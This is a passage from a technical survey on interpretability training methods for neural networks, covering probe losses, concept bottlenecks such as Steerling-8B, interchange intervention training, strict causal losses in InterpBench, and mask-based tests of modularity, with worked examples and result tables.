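Language-modelling loss is the cross-entropy for the next token, so a rise of 0.010 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent, and a rise of 0.14 to 0.20 lowers it by 13 to 18 per cent. The smaller rise was not distinguishable from zero over three runs (95 per cent interval −0.015 to 0.034). The larger rise may occur because storing 512 words in the sixth layer's 768 dimensions leaves too little room for other information. However, the runs with 512 words also used ten times the weight on the probe loss, and the table does not show how much each difference contributed.

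The gain was limited to the words that the heads had to predict. In all eight supervised runs, fresh probes for other words did no better than they did on the model trained without heads. This differs from the Flappy Bird result, perhaps because the bird's speed, height and distance from the pipes are closely related, while the presence of one word reveals little about most others.

### When the probe loss misleads

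With 512 words and no balancing, the heads reached a low loss, but a fresh probe could not decode any of the words. Most of the words were rare, so the heads could do well by always predicting that a word was absent. If a word appears in 1 per cent of passages, a head that always gives it a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of only 0.056 nats, even though it ignores the passage. If each appearance counts 99 times, the best constant prediction becomes one half and the loss rises to about 1.4 nats. The head can then reduce its loss much further only by distinguishing passages that contain the word from those that don't, so training pushes the model to store the word. Balancing the loss raised the AUROC for all 512 words to between 0.97 and 0.99.

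Choosing a different target also helped. With 64 words and an unbalanced loss, reducing λ from 1.0 to 0.3 was enough to bring word presence back to the level of the control. But when the target was the word eight tokens back, probes could still identify it with 95 per cent accuracy at λ = 0.03, without measurably worsening language modelling. A constant guess does badly on this target because there are 64 possible words.

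A probe that is kept fixed while the network trains can also become inaccurate. Dingeto fitted probes to a model, continued training the model, and found that the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there, but training had moved it to different directions from the ones the probes used. A linear map with an added constant, fitted to about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases. A rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. RECAP avoids this problem because its heads change along with the model.

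Dingeto also tried training the model without external labels, by bringing its activations closer to a reconstruction made from a written description of them. This removed information that probes could previously decode, and newly trained probes could not recover it. The reconstruction left out some of the original detail, so the model could match it most easily by dropping that detail too.

### What a bottleneck enforces

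In a concept bottleneck, the answer depends on the concepts by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, adapted this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters built by Guide Labs. An automatic system first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tone. The model's last hidden state h then passes through a concept module, which splits it into three parts before the final layer turns it into word scores:

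h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, û, is the same kind of sum over a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model develops on its own. The residual ε is the rest of h.

The final layer is linear, so we can calculate exactly how each concept affects each word's score. If concept i has direction Kᵢ and the final layer has coefficients W_y for word y, raising the concept's activation by 0.5 changes the word's score by 0.5 Kᵢ · W_y, with everything else fixed. A side probe doesn't let us calculate this effect, because changing its prediction has no effect on the model.

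The guarantee is weaker than in the original bottleneck. Since ε = h − k̂ − û, the three parts add up to h, so without further measures the final layer would receive the same vector as in an ordinary model, and the split would only be a way of describing h. Madsen and colleagues therefore randomly drop parts of ε during training so that the model relies on it less. They also replace k̂ with the version that the correct labels imply, always at the start of training and less often later.

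They add three losses to the language-modelling loss. The concept loss resembles a probe loss and rewards the model for predicting the labelled concepts. Its labels apply to whole passages, so it uses the probability that a concept occurs at least once,

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the tokens the model has to predict. Two tokens with activations of 0.5 give the passage a probability of 0.75. The reconstruction loss trains û to match what is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts, which keeps ε small.

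The independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating information in the named ones. Let Φ and Ψ contain k̂ and û for n tokens, with their averages subtracted, and let d be the number of dimensions. Then

L_independence = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(n − 1)).

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of ΨᵀΦ, each of which measures how one coordinate of û varies with one coordinate of k̂. A value of zero rules out linear relations between û and k̂ but not non-linear ones. The loss also doesn't separate the named concepts from one another, so colour could still overlap with shape inside k̂. The gradients of this loss and the reconstruction loss update only the part of the model that produces û.

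In Steerling-8B, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to word scores, and the residual accounted for the rest. This figure doesn't show how much passed through the named concepts alone. Named concepts may also carry information that their names don't indicate, a problem called leakage. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, and changing it would then alter the output partly for reasons unrelated to sports.

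The module comes just before the final layer, which can only add up the concepts' contributions. If an answer depends on a particular combination of colour and shape, earlier layers must already have worked out that combination. Steerling-8B therefore shows that a large language model can send much of its output through labelled directions, but not that its layers compute with those concepts as separate variables. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the benchmark average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

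### Readable but still unused

A side probe constrains how a network computes a variable from the input, but not whether later layers use it. For example, suppose we take the network that adds three digits by copying its middle unit and train it further with a probe loss for i + j on the first unit and another for k on the third. The task loss and both probe losses are already zero, so training changes nothing, and the network still computes its output without using the first or third unit.

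Larger networks can similarly satisfy a probe loss by writing the variable along a direction that later layers don't use. The variable can also take up little of the representation. If the network stores the variable f multiplied by 0.001, a linear probe can multiply by 1,000 and recover f exactly, unless training penalises large coefficients.

RECAP seems to have produced this kind of unused storage. Dingeto reports that patching the layer where the heads read the words barely changed the model's behaviour, with an effect of about 0.003, and concludes that RECAP certifies what a layer stores, not what the model uses. The words also became harder to decode when training continued without the heads. For the 64 balanced words, the AUROC of fresh probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps, and almost to the control's level by 2,000. If later layers had relied on this information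 to predict text, the language-modelling loss should have helped preserve it. Applying the probe loss at every tenth step was enough to keep much of it decodable.

Better performance on the main task does not show that the network uses the information it was trained to store, because the extra loss may improve the network by another route. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Before answering, the models produce a few internal vectors, which an extra loss trains to match the relevant part of the image. This loss compares vectors directly instead of using a probe, but it supervises a hidden state in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions and then erased these vectors, added noise to them, or swapped in vectors from another question. On a visual search test of 191 questions, accuracy never changed by more than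 about four points, or eight questions.

Yet the five versions differed by almost 15 points on the same test. The versions whose vectors matched the image most closely had the lowest accuracy, 57.1 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the standard version. Corrupting the vectors made little difference, so Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to weights that the model uses both to produce the vectors and to answer the question. Five versions of one base model do not establish a general rule, and a backup elsewhere in the model could compensate for corrupted vectors and so hide some of their use. Still, the result shows why a change in accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses the supervised variable.

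A probe loss may lead a network to use a variable by making it easier for later layers to read. Those layers are trained on the task loss, and if a linear readout of the variable would reduce that loss, gradient descent may well produce one. This is plausible for Flappy Bird, where speed and height help to determine the next distances. It is less likely when the network already has another way to get the answer, since a second one would bring little benefit. Researchers therefore still have to test whether the network uses the variable.

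### Testing a network trained this way

The head's own loss cannot be used to test decodability, as the case of the 512 rare words showed. An evaluation needs new probes, fitted to new data after training, and a control network trained the same way but without the probe loss. It should also include combinations of values that the heads were not trained on, because a network could reach a low probe loss by using a separate pattern for each combination in the training data.

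Evaluating the probe loss requires interchange interventions at the layer where it was applied, on both the trained network and the control. If the predicted changes occur equally often in both, the probe loss has made the variable easier to read without making the network depend on it more.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar design for models that track a changing state through a series of moves. One model learned to write the state after every move, while a control trained on the same moves learned to write only the final state. On one task, the best probe accuracy for the state was 96.5 per cent in the first model and 51.5 per cent in the control. The study then edits the state at one step and checks whether the next state follows from the edited one. Random edits produced the predicted state only 2 per cent of the time. Unlike a side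 probe, this supervision gives later computation direct access to the supervised state, because the model writes the state as text and then reads it back.

When such interventions fail, raising λ is unlikely to help, because the probe loss still sends no gradient to the later layers. Researchers can instead train the network to respond to interventions. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) defines a network's intervenability as how effectively edits to its concepts change its output, and fine-tunes ordinary networks to increase it. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned classifiers responded to such edits better than concept bottleneck models did. A causal loss similarly trains a network's response to interchange interventions.

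## Training with a causal loss

A causal loss trains a network to pass the swap test. Before training, the researcher chooses a causal model and an alignment. Training then repeatedly swaps part of the network's internal state, makes the matching change in the causal model, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its answer closer to the causal model's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as interchange intervention training.

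### How the loss reaches the weights

For a variable V aligned with part L of the network, the causal loss is

L_causal(θ) = Σ loss(N^(L←s)(b), C^(V←s)(b)).

The sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s, and θ are the network's weights. The label is the causal model's output after the swap. The network also trains on ordinary examples, so the full loss is the task loss plus a weighted causal loss.

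Training with a causal loss keeps the alignment fixed and changes the network. Distributed alignment search minimises nearly the same quantity, but it freezes the network and trains a rotation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show with GPT-2 that in *pyvene*, a software library for interventions, the main difference in the code is one line that lets gradients reach the model's weights.

The gradient passes from the output back through the later layers to the point of the swap, where it splits in two. The gradient for the swapped part continues back through the earlier layers as they processed the source, because that part came from the source run. The rest continues through the same layers as they processed the base. The weights in these earlier layers can therefore receive two updates, which push the source run to put the right value of V into L and the base run to keep everything else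 the answer needs outside L.

Unlike a probe loss, a causal loss also sends a gradient to the layers after the representation. It can therefore change the adding network that copies its middle unit, which a probe loss left unchanged. Suppose we align i + j with the first unit, use 1, 2, 3 as the base input, and swap in the value 9 for that unit. The network still outputs 6, but the label is 9 + 3 = 12. With a squared-error loss, a gradient step raises the first unit's output weight from zero.

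A causal loss penalises all 54 failed colour swaps in the table code for the nine coloured shapes. Training could reduce these errors by reorganising the vector into a factored code or by keeping the table code and changing how the later layers read it, and the loss doesn't favour either solution.

If the causal loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. This is because no term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means that every term is zero. If the loss function is zero only when the network and the causal model give the same answer, then they agree on every swap.

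This guarantee covers only the swaps in the sum, and researchers usually train on a sample of pairs. Geiger and colleagues also swap one variable at a time. If a causal model has three or more variables, success on those swaps does not guarantee the right answer when several variables take their values from different sources.

### A network that computes "and"

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that takes two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true. Its two hidden units are

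h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is greater than zero. When both inputs are true the result is 0.05, and for the other three inputs it is −0.45 or lower, so the network is always right.

The causal model stores a and b separately and then combines them. The alignment matches a with unit h₁ and b with unit h₂. Probing does not reveal a problem with this alignment. h₁ is at least 0.45 when a is true and at most 0.05 when a is false, so a threshold of 0.25 decodes a perfectly. A linear probe that reads both units can also recover a exactly, since (0.5h₁ − 0.05h₂) / 0.2225 = a.

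There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network fails to match the causal model on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25 per cent. That is not much better than the 75 per cent (24 of 32) it would score if the swaps had no effect.

All six failures occur where the causal model outputs "true". A swap combines the first unit from one input with the second unit from another, and the output should be "true" whenever *a* is true in the first input and *b* is true in the second. The table shows the four such combinations. Each arises twice, once by swapping the first unit and once by swapping the second.

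| Input (a, b) that supplies h₁ | Input (a, b) that supplies h₂ | Output before the update | Output after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | true, true | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| true, true | false, true | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| true, false | true, true | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| true, false | false, true | −0.05 | 0.13 |

In the original network, each unit receives a small contribution from the other unit's variable. If either contribution is missing, the total is no longer above zero.

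One training update on the last combination repairs all six failures. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the swap replaces the first unit's value. The hidden state is then (0.45, 0.5), which no ordinary input produces. Because the label is "true", gradient descent raises the output. Using the source run, it increases the weight connecting a to the first unit from 0.45 to 0.5012. Using the base run, it increases the weight connecting b to the second unit from 0.5 to 0.5512. The bias rises from −1 to −0.9488, and the two output weights rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The network still answers all four ordinary inputs correctly.

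This also shows why the converse of the guarantee fails. The causal model is now a causal abstraction of the network, since all 32 swaps give the right answer. But an output of 0.13 is only weakly positive, and a logistic loss (cross-entropy for a yes-or-no answer) would still be about 0.63 for that combination. The two weights of 0.05 that mix the variables are also unchanged. A causal loss makes the network's answers depend on the right variables without necessarily removing every trace of the others.

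### Pointing at a handwritten digit

Geiger and colleagues compared the causal loss with a probe loss in three experiments. In the first, the input to ResNet-18, an image-classification network, was a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit was a pointer to the answer, which was the top-right digit if the pointer was 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it was 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it was 7 to 9.

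The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. Every digit appeared in other positions during training, but the test required the network to recognise digits in positions where they had never appeared.

The causal model stores the four digits and uses the first to choose among the others. It takes the correct labels from the dataset and does not describe how to recognise a digit. The researchers divided an early layer into quadrants and aligned each quadrant with the digit in that corner. They also treated the four variables as the same type, so that a swap could move the state of one quadrant into another.

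| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Interchange accuracy, training images (%) | Interchange accuracy, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Probe loss | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Causal loss | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| Causal loss and probe loss | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Causal loss without typing | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

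All six networks were more than 99 per cent accurate on the training images. The probe loss did not improve accuracy on the test images, probably because the probe for the top-right corner, like the networks, was never trained on images with a 1, 2 or 3 there.

The last row explains much of the causal loss's success. Without typing, a swap can put only a top-right state into the top-right quadrant, so the later layers still never receive a 1, 2 or 3 from that corner. A typed swap can copy a 1 from the bottom left into the top right, and the causal model supplies the correct answer. The network therefore trains on internal versions of the missing placements. Data augmentation does the same with images, by moving a quadrant of one picture into another and labelling the result with the causal model. It reached 90.90 per cent, and the causal loss added about three points to that. Most of the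 gain therefore seems to come from filling in the missing combinations.

The standard network scored 88.80 per cent on swaps of training images, although nobody had trained it to respond to swaps. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to the network's convolutions, which keep information from one part of an image in the corresponding part of each layer. But this structure did not carry over to the test images.

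### Following commands and comparing sentences

The second experiment used ReaSCAN. In this task, a network reads a command and a small grid world and outputs the actions that take an agent to the right object. The causal model extracts the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target, and calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it. The researchers split a 75-dimensional vector into three equal parts, one for each property, and a 100-dimensional vector into two halves, one for each distance.

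The tests covered four kinds of novelty. Two used objects missing from the training commands, which included yellow circles and red squares but no yellow squares, and big cylinders but no small ones. In the third, the target lay to the south-west, a direction absent from training. In the fourth, the agent needed 11 to 13 actions, whereas training had never required more than 10.

| Training | Novel colour (%) | Novel size (%) | Novel direction (%) | Novel length (%) |
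|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| Probe loss | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| Causal loss | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| Causal loss and probe loss | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

The figures are the share of action sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three runs. The probe loss helped as much as the causal loss with yellow squares, where the two differed by less than the variation between runs, but it did not help with small cylinders. So making the properties easier to read is sometimes enough for the later layers to combine them in a new way, but not reliably. Even networks trained with both losses mostly failed on new directions and longer routes. Interchange accuracy followed a similar pattern, rising on novel sizes from 35.57 per cent with standard training to 75.34 per cent with both losses.

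The third experiment returned to BERT and to sentence pairs such as those about bakers and bread. The earlier study had found that BERT only partly stored the relation between matching phrases. Geiger and colleagues trained it to store this relation, using a causal model with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. They aligned this variable with the vector above the first sentence's verb and tried six layers. From layer 6 onward, accuracy on the task and on swaps came close to 100 per cent. When they used one of the first few layers, accuracy on the task was lower.

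Networks trained with data augmentation also solved the task almost perfectly, but their interchange accuracy at the chosen locations was very low. The causal loss made no difference to the quality of the answers in this case. Its benefit was that the researchers knew where the variable was and could change it. The low score for augmentation does not prove that those networks lacked the variable, because nothing in their training required them to store it where the researchers had chosen to look.

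### Why the two losses combine well

Geiger and colleagues report that combining the causal loss and probe loss gave the highest accuracy in both the pointer and navigation tasks. BERT also benefited from the combination when the aligned vector was in layer 6 or later. They did not test why the combination helped, but the gradients may explain it.

The gradient of a causal loss reaches the aligned representation only through the later layers. In the adding network, the first unit's output weight is zero, so at first the unit receives no gradient from the causal loss. The loss can train the later layers to use the unit, but it cannot improve what the unit stores until they do. In a larger network the gradient would rarely be exactly zero, but it may be weak or misleading while the later layers still depend on something else.

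A probe loss trains the representation directly, using the correct value of the variable as the target. This quickly makes the variable available to later layers, and the causal loss trains those layers to use it. Unlike a probe loss, the causal loss also penalises the network for storing shape in the part aligned with colour if later layers read shape from there, because swapping that part then changes the shape in the answer.

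### Computation outside the alignment

Interchange intervention training never swaps the unaligned parts of a network, so they may still contribute to the answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes 3x + 2 and has three units, only one of them aligned with the causal model. A simple version has units with the values x, x and −x and the output

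3h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + 2.

The second and third units cancel on every ordinary input. They also cancel when we swap the first unit, so the causal loss is zero. But if we swap the second unit, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the output becomes 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9. The causal model gives that unit no role, so the output should still be 5.

Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss,

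L_strict = Σ loss(N^(U←s)(b), y_b),

where U is an unaligned part and y_b is the correct answer for the base. Swapping such a part should leave the answer unchanged, and the loss penalises the network when it doesn't. An unaligned part can still add a constant, since swapping one constant for an identical one has no effect. The loss also constrains these parts only on the kinds of input used in training.

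InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers, built with this strict training, for testing methods that search for circuits. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. Researchers cannot easily check a circuit they find in an ordinary network, because the correct circuit is unknown. A program called Tracr can compile a short algorithm into a transformer's weights, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network. InterpBench uses compiled transformers as the causal models for 85 of its networks. The causal model for the remaining network is a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers proposed for indirect object identification.

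For their evaluation, Gupta and colleagues trained 16 networks until every swap in the validation data, aligned or unaligned, gave the right result. In another set, trained with the ordinary causal loss, the aligned parts also behaved correctly, but some unaligned parts had large effects on the answer. These effects were small in the 16 strictly trained networks. A strictly trained network's weight distribution also looked much more like an ordinary network's than a compiled network's did.

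The collection showed differences between search methods that earlier tests could not detect. ACDC, which finds circuits by intervening on connections, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

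This ranking may depend partly on how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in them, possibly because of training to perfect accuracy, and suggest that this could explain why two of the gradient-based methods did worse. Replacing unaligned parts of the networks with their average values did not change the answers, but replacing them with zeros did. Parts outside the intended circuit may therefore contribute to the answers, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, and it would also remove any constant contribution that strict training allows. The networks are tiny and each performs one task, so a method that succeeds on them could still fail on a large language model.

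### Letters inside word pieces

Most language models read text as words and word fragments, so they receive no direct information about spelling. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a causal loss to make T5-small, a small pretrained language model, store individual letters. The method reserves half of a 512-dimensional vector for spelling and divides it into 16 slots of 16 dimensions, one for each letter of a word fragment.

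In the string-reversal task, the causal model stores each letter and outputs the letters in reverse order. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", copying the source's first letter into the base's third slot should change the answer from "cba" to "dba". As with the handwritten digits, swaps between different positions encourage the network to represent a letter the same way wherever it occurs.

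| Task and test set | Ordinary training (%) | With causal loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal, familiar word fragments | 49.29 | 59.72 |
| Reversal, new word fragments | 0.25 | 28.01 |
| Unscrambling, familiar word fragments | 97.80 | 98.97 |
| Unscrambling, new word fragments | 2.91 | 72.63 |
| Spelling correction that depends on context | 36.59 | 46.55 |
| Word search, new word fragments | 24.07 | 61.27 |
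| Word search, overlapping words and paraphrased clues | 64.13 | 64.82 |

The large gains on new fragments depended on an extra step at test time. Huang and colleagues replaced each fragment that was not in the training data with familiar fragments, then filled the letter slots with the average vector for each letter. This works only if each slot can be changed separately, so the gains are also evidence that the information is stored in structured form. But the ordinary model had no slots to fill, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the causal loss and the extra step.

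Models that read text letter by letter were still much better at reversal. One of them, ByT5, scored 99.09 per cent on the new fragments. But T5-small trained with the causal loss outperformed all the letter-based models in the study when the answer depended on meaning as well as spelling. For example, "actuall" should become "actual" before "name" but "actually" before "happy". GPT-3, which is far larger and had no causal loss, scored higher still on these cases, at 78.40 per cent, so scale helped more than the added structure.

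### Predicting blood glucose

A correct causal model is easy to write down for tasks with digits and letters. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) tried the method on a problem where the causal model is an approximation. They trained networks to predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. Their causal model was a simulator whose equations track 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the blood.

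The main network had one small module for each quantity, connected in the same way as the simulator's variables. The simulator advances through time, but the network predicted the final values in a single step. Leaving out the intermediate times created two loops in which quantities depended on each other, so Esponera and Cinà removed the loops by deleting terms from the equations.

With this amended simulator, the causal loss lowered the average prediction error at all four times. The mean squared error fell by about 96 (mg/dL)² at 60 minutes and 128 at 120 minutes, but the results of different runs overlapped, and the researchers considered their sample too small for a significance test. When they restored the deleted terms, none of the four networks they tried improved on every measure at every time. The researchers had deleted these terms to suit the method, although the terms describe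 feedback that matters in real patients. The study used only simulated patients.

The researchers also calculated the causal loss separately for each module. It was highest for the glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin, which indicated that the network had learned these parts of the simulator least well. The overall prediction error does not provide this information.

### Larger language models

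The original experiments used ResNet-18, BERT and a small navigation network. In 2026, researchers applied related losses to language models with more than a billion parameters, using modified methods that avoid some of the original requirements.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report their own internal signals, such as a particular neuron's activation at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with another value, the reports often did not change to match, particularly for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information that normally varies with it.

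Tang and colleagues then set the activation to a random value v during training and rewarded the model for reporting v. Their full loss is

L = w L_natural + (1 − w) L_intervention + β L_KL,

where the first term rewards accurate reports of natural activations and the last keeps the model's text predictions close to the original ones. The random values replace the source input, and the causal model is simply that the report equals the activation, so there is no doubt about its correctness. In their main experiments, on models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, reports followed the replaced values much better, while reports of natural values stayed as accurate or improved slightly. The advantage on natural values was larger for text unlike the training data. The training carried over to other word positions but not to neurons or layers that it had not included.

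Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, uses training to shrink a model's circuit for a task. The method cuts the connections that seem least important, replacing the activations they carry with those from a similar prompt that has a different answer. It then trains a small set of added weights so that the model reproduces its original predictions through the remaining connections. The method keeps a cut only if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of its original level and general language modelling performance stays within 5 per cent. Across four tasks and eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, the circuits were smaller than those from the best published search method in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

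This resembles strict training, because it trains the model to work without anything outside a chosen part. But no causal model specifies what that part should compute. Although the result is easier to inspect, a researcher still has to find out which variables it contains.

*CAuSE* (2025) uses the original objective to tie written explanations to the decisions of a classifier that takes several kinds of input. It says the objective guarantees that interventions on the two models have analogous effects, but this guarantee holds only if the loss reaches zero.

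### What a causal loss requires

The researcher has to supply a correct causal model. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the model is wrong, the loss trains the network to reproduce the error, and Huang and colleagues add that training is likely to amplify any bias in the causal model. The model need not be complete. A single variable was enough for BERT, and the causal model for the pointer task omitted digit recognition, which was left to the network. But even a partial model has to give the right answer after every swap, and nobody can yet write one for many of the tasks that people would like to understand. Tomaszewski avoids this requirement by having a model learn from the observed effects of interventions, though the researcher then cannot choose what structure the network acquires.

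The choice of alignment also affects the results. In the pointer task, training worked only when each quadrant lay directly above its own digit, and layers near the output were ineffective. Geiger and colleagues also found that the alignment substantially affected performance in the navigation task. The theory offers little guidance on where to put a variable or how many dimensions to give it, so researchers try several options. Each attempt requires retraining the network, whereas someone testing a finished network only has to repeat the swaps.

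Every swap also needs a label. A program can supply labels for digits, letters and short commands, but the right answer for ordinary text is often unclear. If we replace one character's motive in a story with another's, many continuations are acceptable. Researchers also have to decide which inputs to pair. Geiger and colleagues report that the way they formed the pairs affected performance, but they could not say which way is best. Each swap adds computation because the network has to process two inputs.

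Finally, the loss compares only answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the same point about interchange intervention accuracy, which uses the causal model's output but not its variables, its mechanisms or the connections between them. Swapped states such as (0.45, 0.5) in the "and" network may never arise naturally, so a large network could in principle learn to handle them by a separate route and process ordinary inputs as before. The pointer task gives some evidence against this, since training on swaps raised accuracy on ordinary test images from zero to 94 per cent. There is no such evidence when a causal loss improves only the response to swaps, as it did for BERT in comparison with data augmentation.

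## Whether the added losses make a network modular

A modular network has parts that do separate jobs, and it reuses a part wherever the same job arises. Researchers who train with a probe loss or a causal loss usually check the network's representations and answers, but modularity also depends on the weights. A network can represent variables separately even if the weights that compute them are thoroughly mixed.

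### Three kinds of modularity

Suppose a network receives two coloured shapes and has to name the colour and shape of each. It could be modular in three ways. Each variable could have its own place in the representation. Each job could have its own weights, so that removing the weights that detect colour would leave shape detection intact. And the network could use the same weights to detect the colour of both objects. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested networks for the last two properties, which they call specialisation and reuse.

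A variable can have its own place even if no job has its own weights. Take a network whose first layer computes u = i + j and v = i − j from two digits, and whose second layer computes

i = (u + v) / 2 and j = (u − v) / 2.

The second layer stores the two digits separately, so probes and swaps both succeed there. But if we delete u, the network gets both digits wrong, because all the first-layer weights are used for both variables.

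Specialisation doesn't imply reuse either. One network might detect both colours by applying a single detector twice, while another might use two identical detectors. If both networks compute the same vector at some layer and process it the same way afterwards, they have the same task loss and the same probe and causal losses at that layer, so none of these losses favours the single detector.

| Added loss | Own place for each variable | Own weights for each job | Same weights when a job recurs |
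|---|---|---|---|
| Probe loss | makes it readable, but not necessarily separately changeable | no direct pressure | no direct pressure |
| Causal loss | yes, at the aligned layer | no direct pressure on earlier layers | no direct pressure |
| Strict causal loss | yes | yes, for the components it swaps | no direct pressure |

If the strict loss also swapped the first layer's units, it would penalise the network with u and v, because changing either unit changes the answer and neither is aligned with a variable. Typed swaps encourage some reuse by favouring a common format across positions, but the network could still use separate weights to read each position.

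Gradient descent may still tend to produce shared weights, for example if they are quicker to learn. Researchers have mostly studied this in networks trained without any of these losses.

### Finding a subnetwork with a mask

To find the weights that do a job, Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network and learn a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Each weight wᵢ gets a number lᵢ that determines the probability of keeping it, initially 0.9. Training samples masks from these probabilities and minimises

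loss on the chosen job + α Σ lᵢ.

The second term pushes the network to discard every weight the task does not need. The mask has to be all-or-nothing, because a mask that could rescale weights might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one. At the end, the researchers keep the weights whose probability exceeds one half.

They then run two tests. In the first, they keep only the selected weights, and the network should do the chosen job and fail at others. In the second, they invert the mask to remove only those weights, and the network should fail at the chosen job but still do the others. The second test is an ablation, like the lesions described earlier, but it removes weights instead of information in a representation.

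Counting shared weights can be misleading when tasks use different numbers of weights. In one experiment by Csordás and colleagues, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every weight used for addition were also used for multiplication, the overlap divided by the union would be 1/3.8, or 26 per cent. Dividing by the smaller set would give 100 per cent. They therefore rely mainly on how much performance falls.

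### Two adders for the same sum

Csordás and colleagues tested specialisation by training networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that selected the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units, which favours shared weights. The masks still overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. When they kept only the weights for one operation, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation whichever the input selected. An LSTM tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

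The test for reuse was simpler. The network had to compute a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each pair. A single adder could compute both sums if the network routed each pair through it. A feedforward network cannot do this for both pairs at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time. The LSTM could process the pairs one after the other.

| Network and weights kept | Accuracy on a + b (%) | Accuracy on c + d (%) |
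|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, only those for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| Feedforward, all except those for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| LSTM, only those for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| LSTM, all except those for a + b | 2 | 100 |

The LSTM had learned addition twice, once for each sum. Removing the weights for the first sum, a + b, reduced accuracy on it to 2 per cent, where guessing would give 1 per cent, so the network had no general backup. The removal did not destroy the second sum, as it would have if the LSTM had used one adder for both.

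Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits under a series of fixed rearrangements of the pixels. The network shared few weights between arrangements until it began to run out of unused ones, although it could have learned a new first layer to undo each rearrangement and reused all the later layers. When the researchers gave weights already in use a higher starting probability of selection than unused ones (about 0.88 against 0.27), the later layers shared many more, so reuse was possible but training did not favour it.

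They suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring numbers from different places into the same format and send each result to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, which makes a common format hard to learn. If this is right, typed swaps address part of the problem because they directly train the network to use a common format.

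A further experiment used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into a series of actions. Csordás and colleagues first trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in the LSTM's output layer the mask had removed almost half of the weights for the jump action. The full network therefore used weights specific to those combinations, although the same rules govern the other commands. This conclusion is less certain than the one about addition, because a network masked using fewer kinds of command might rely on a shortcut that the full network does not normally use.

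### Subroutines inside one task

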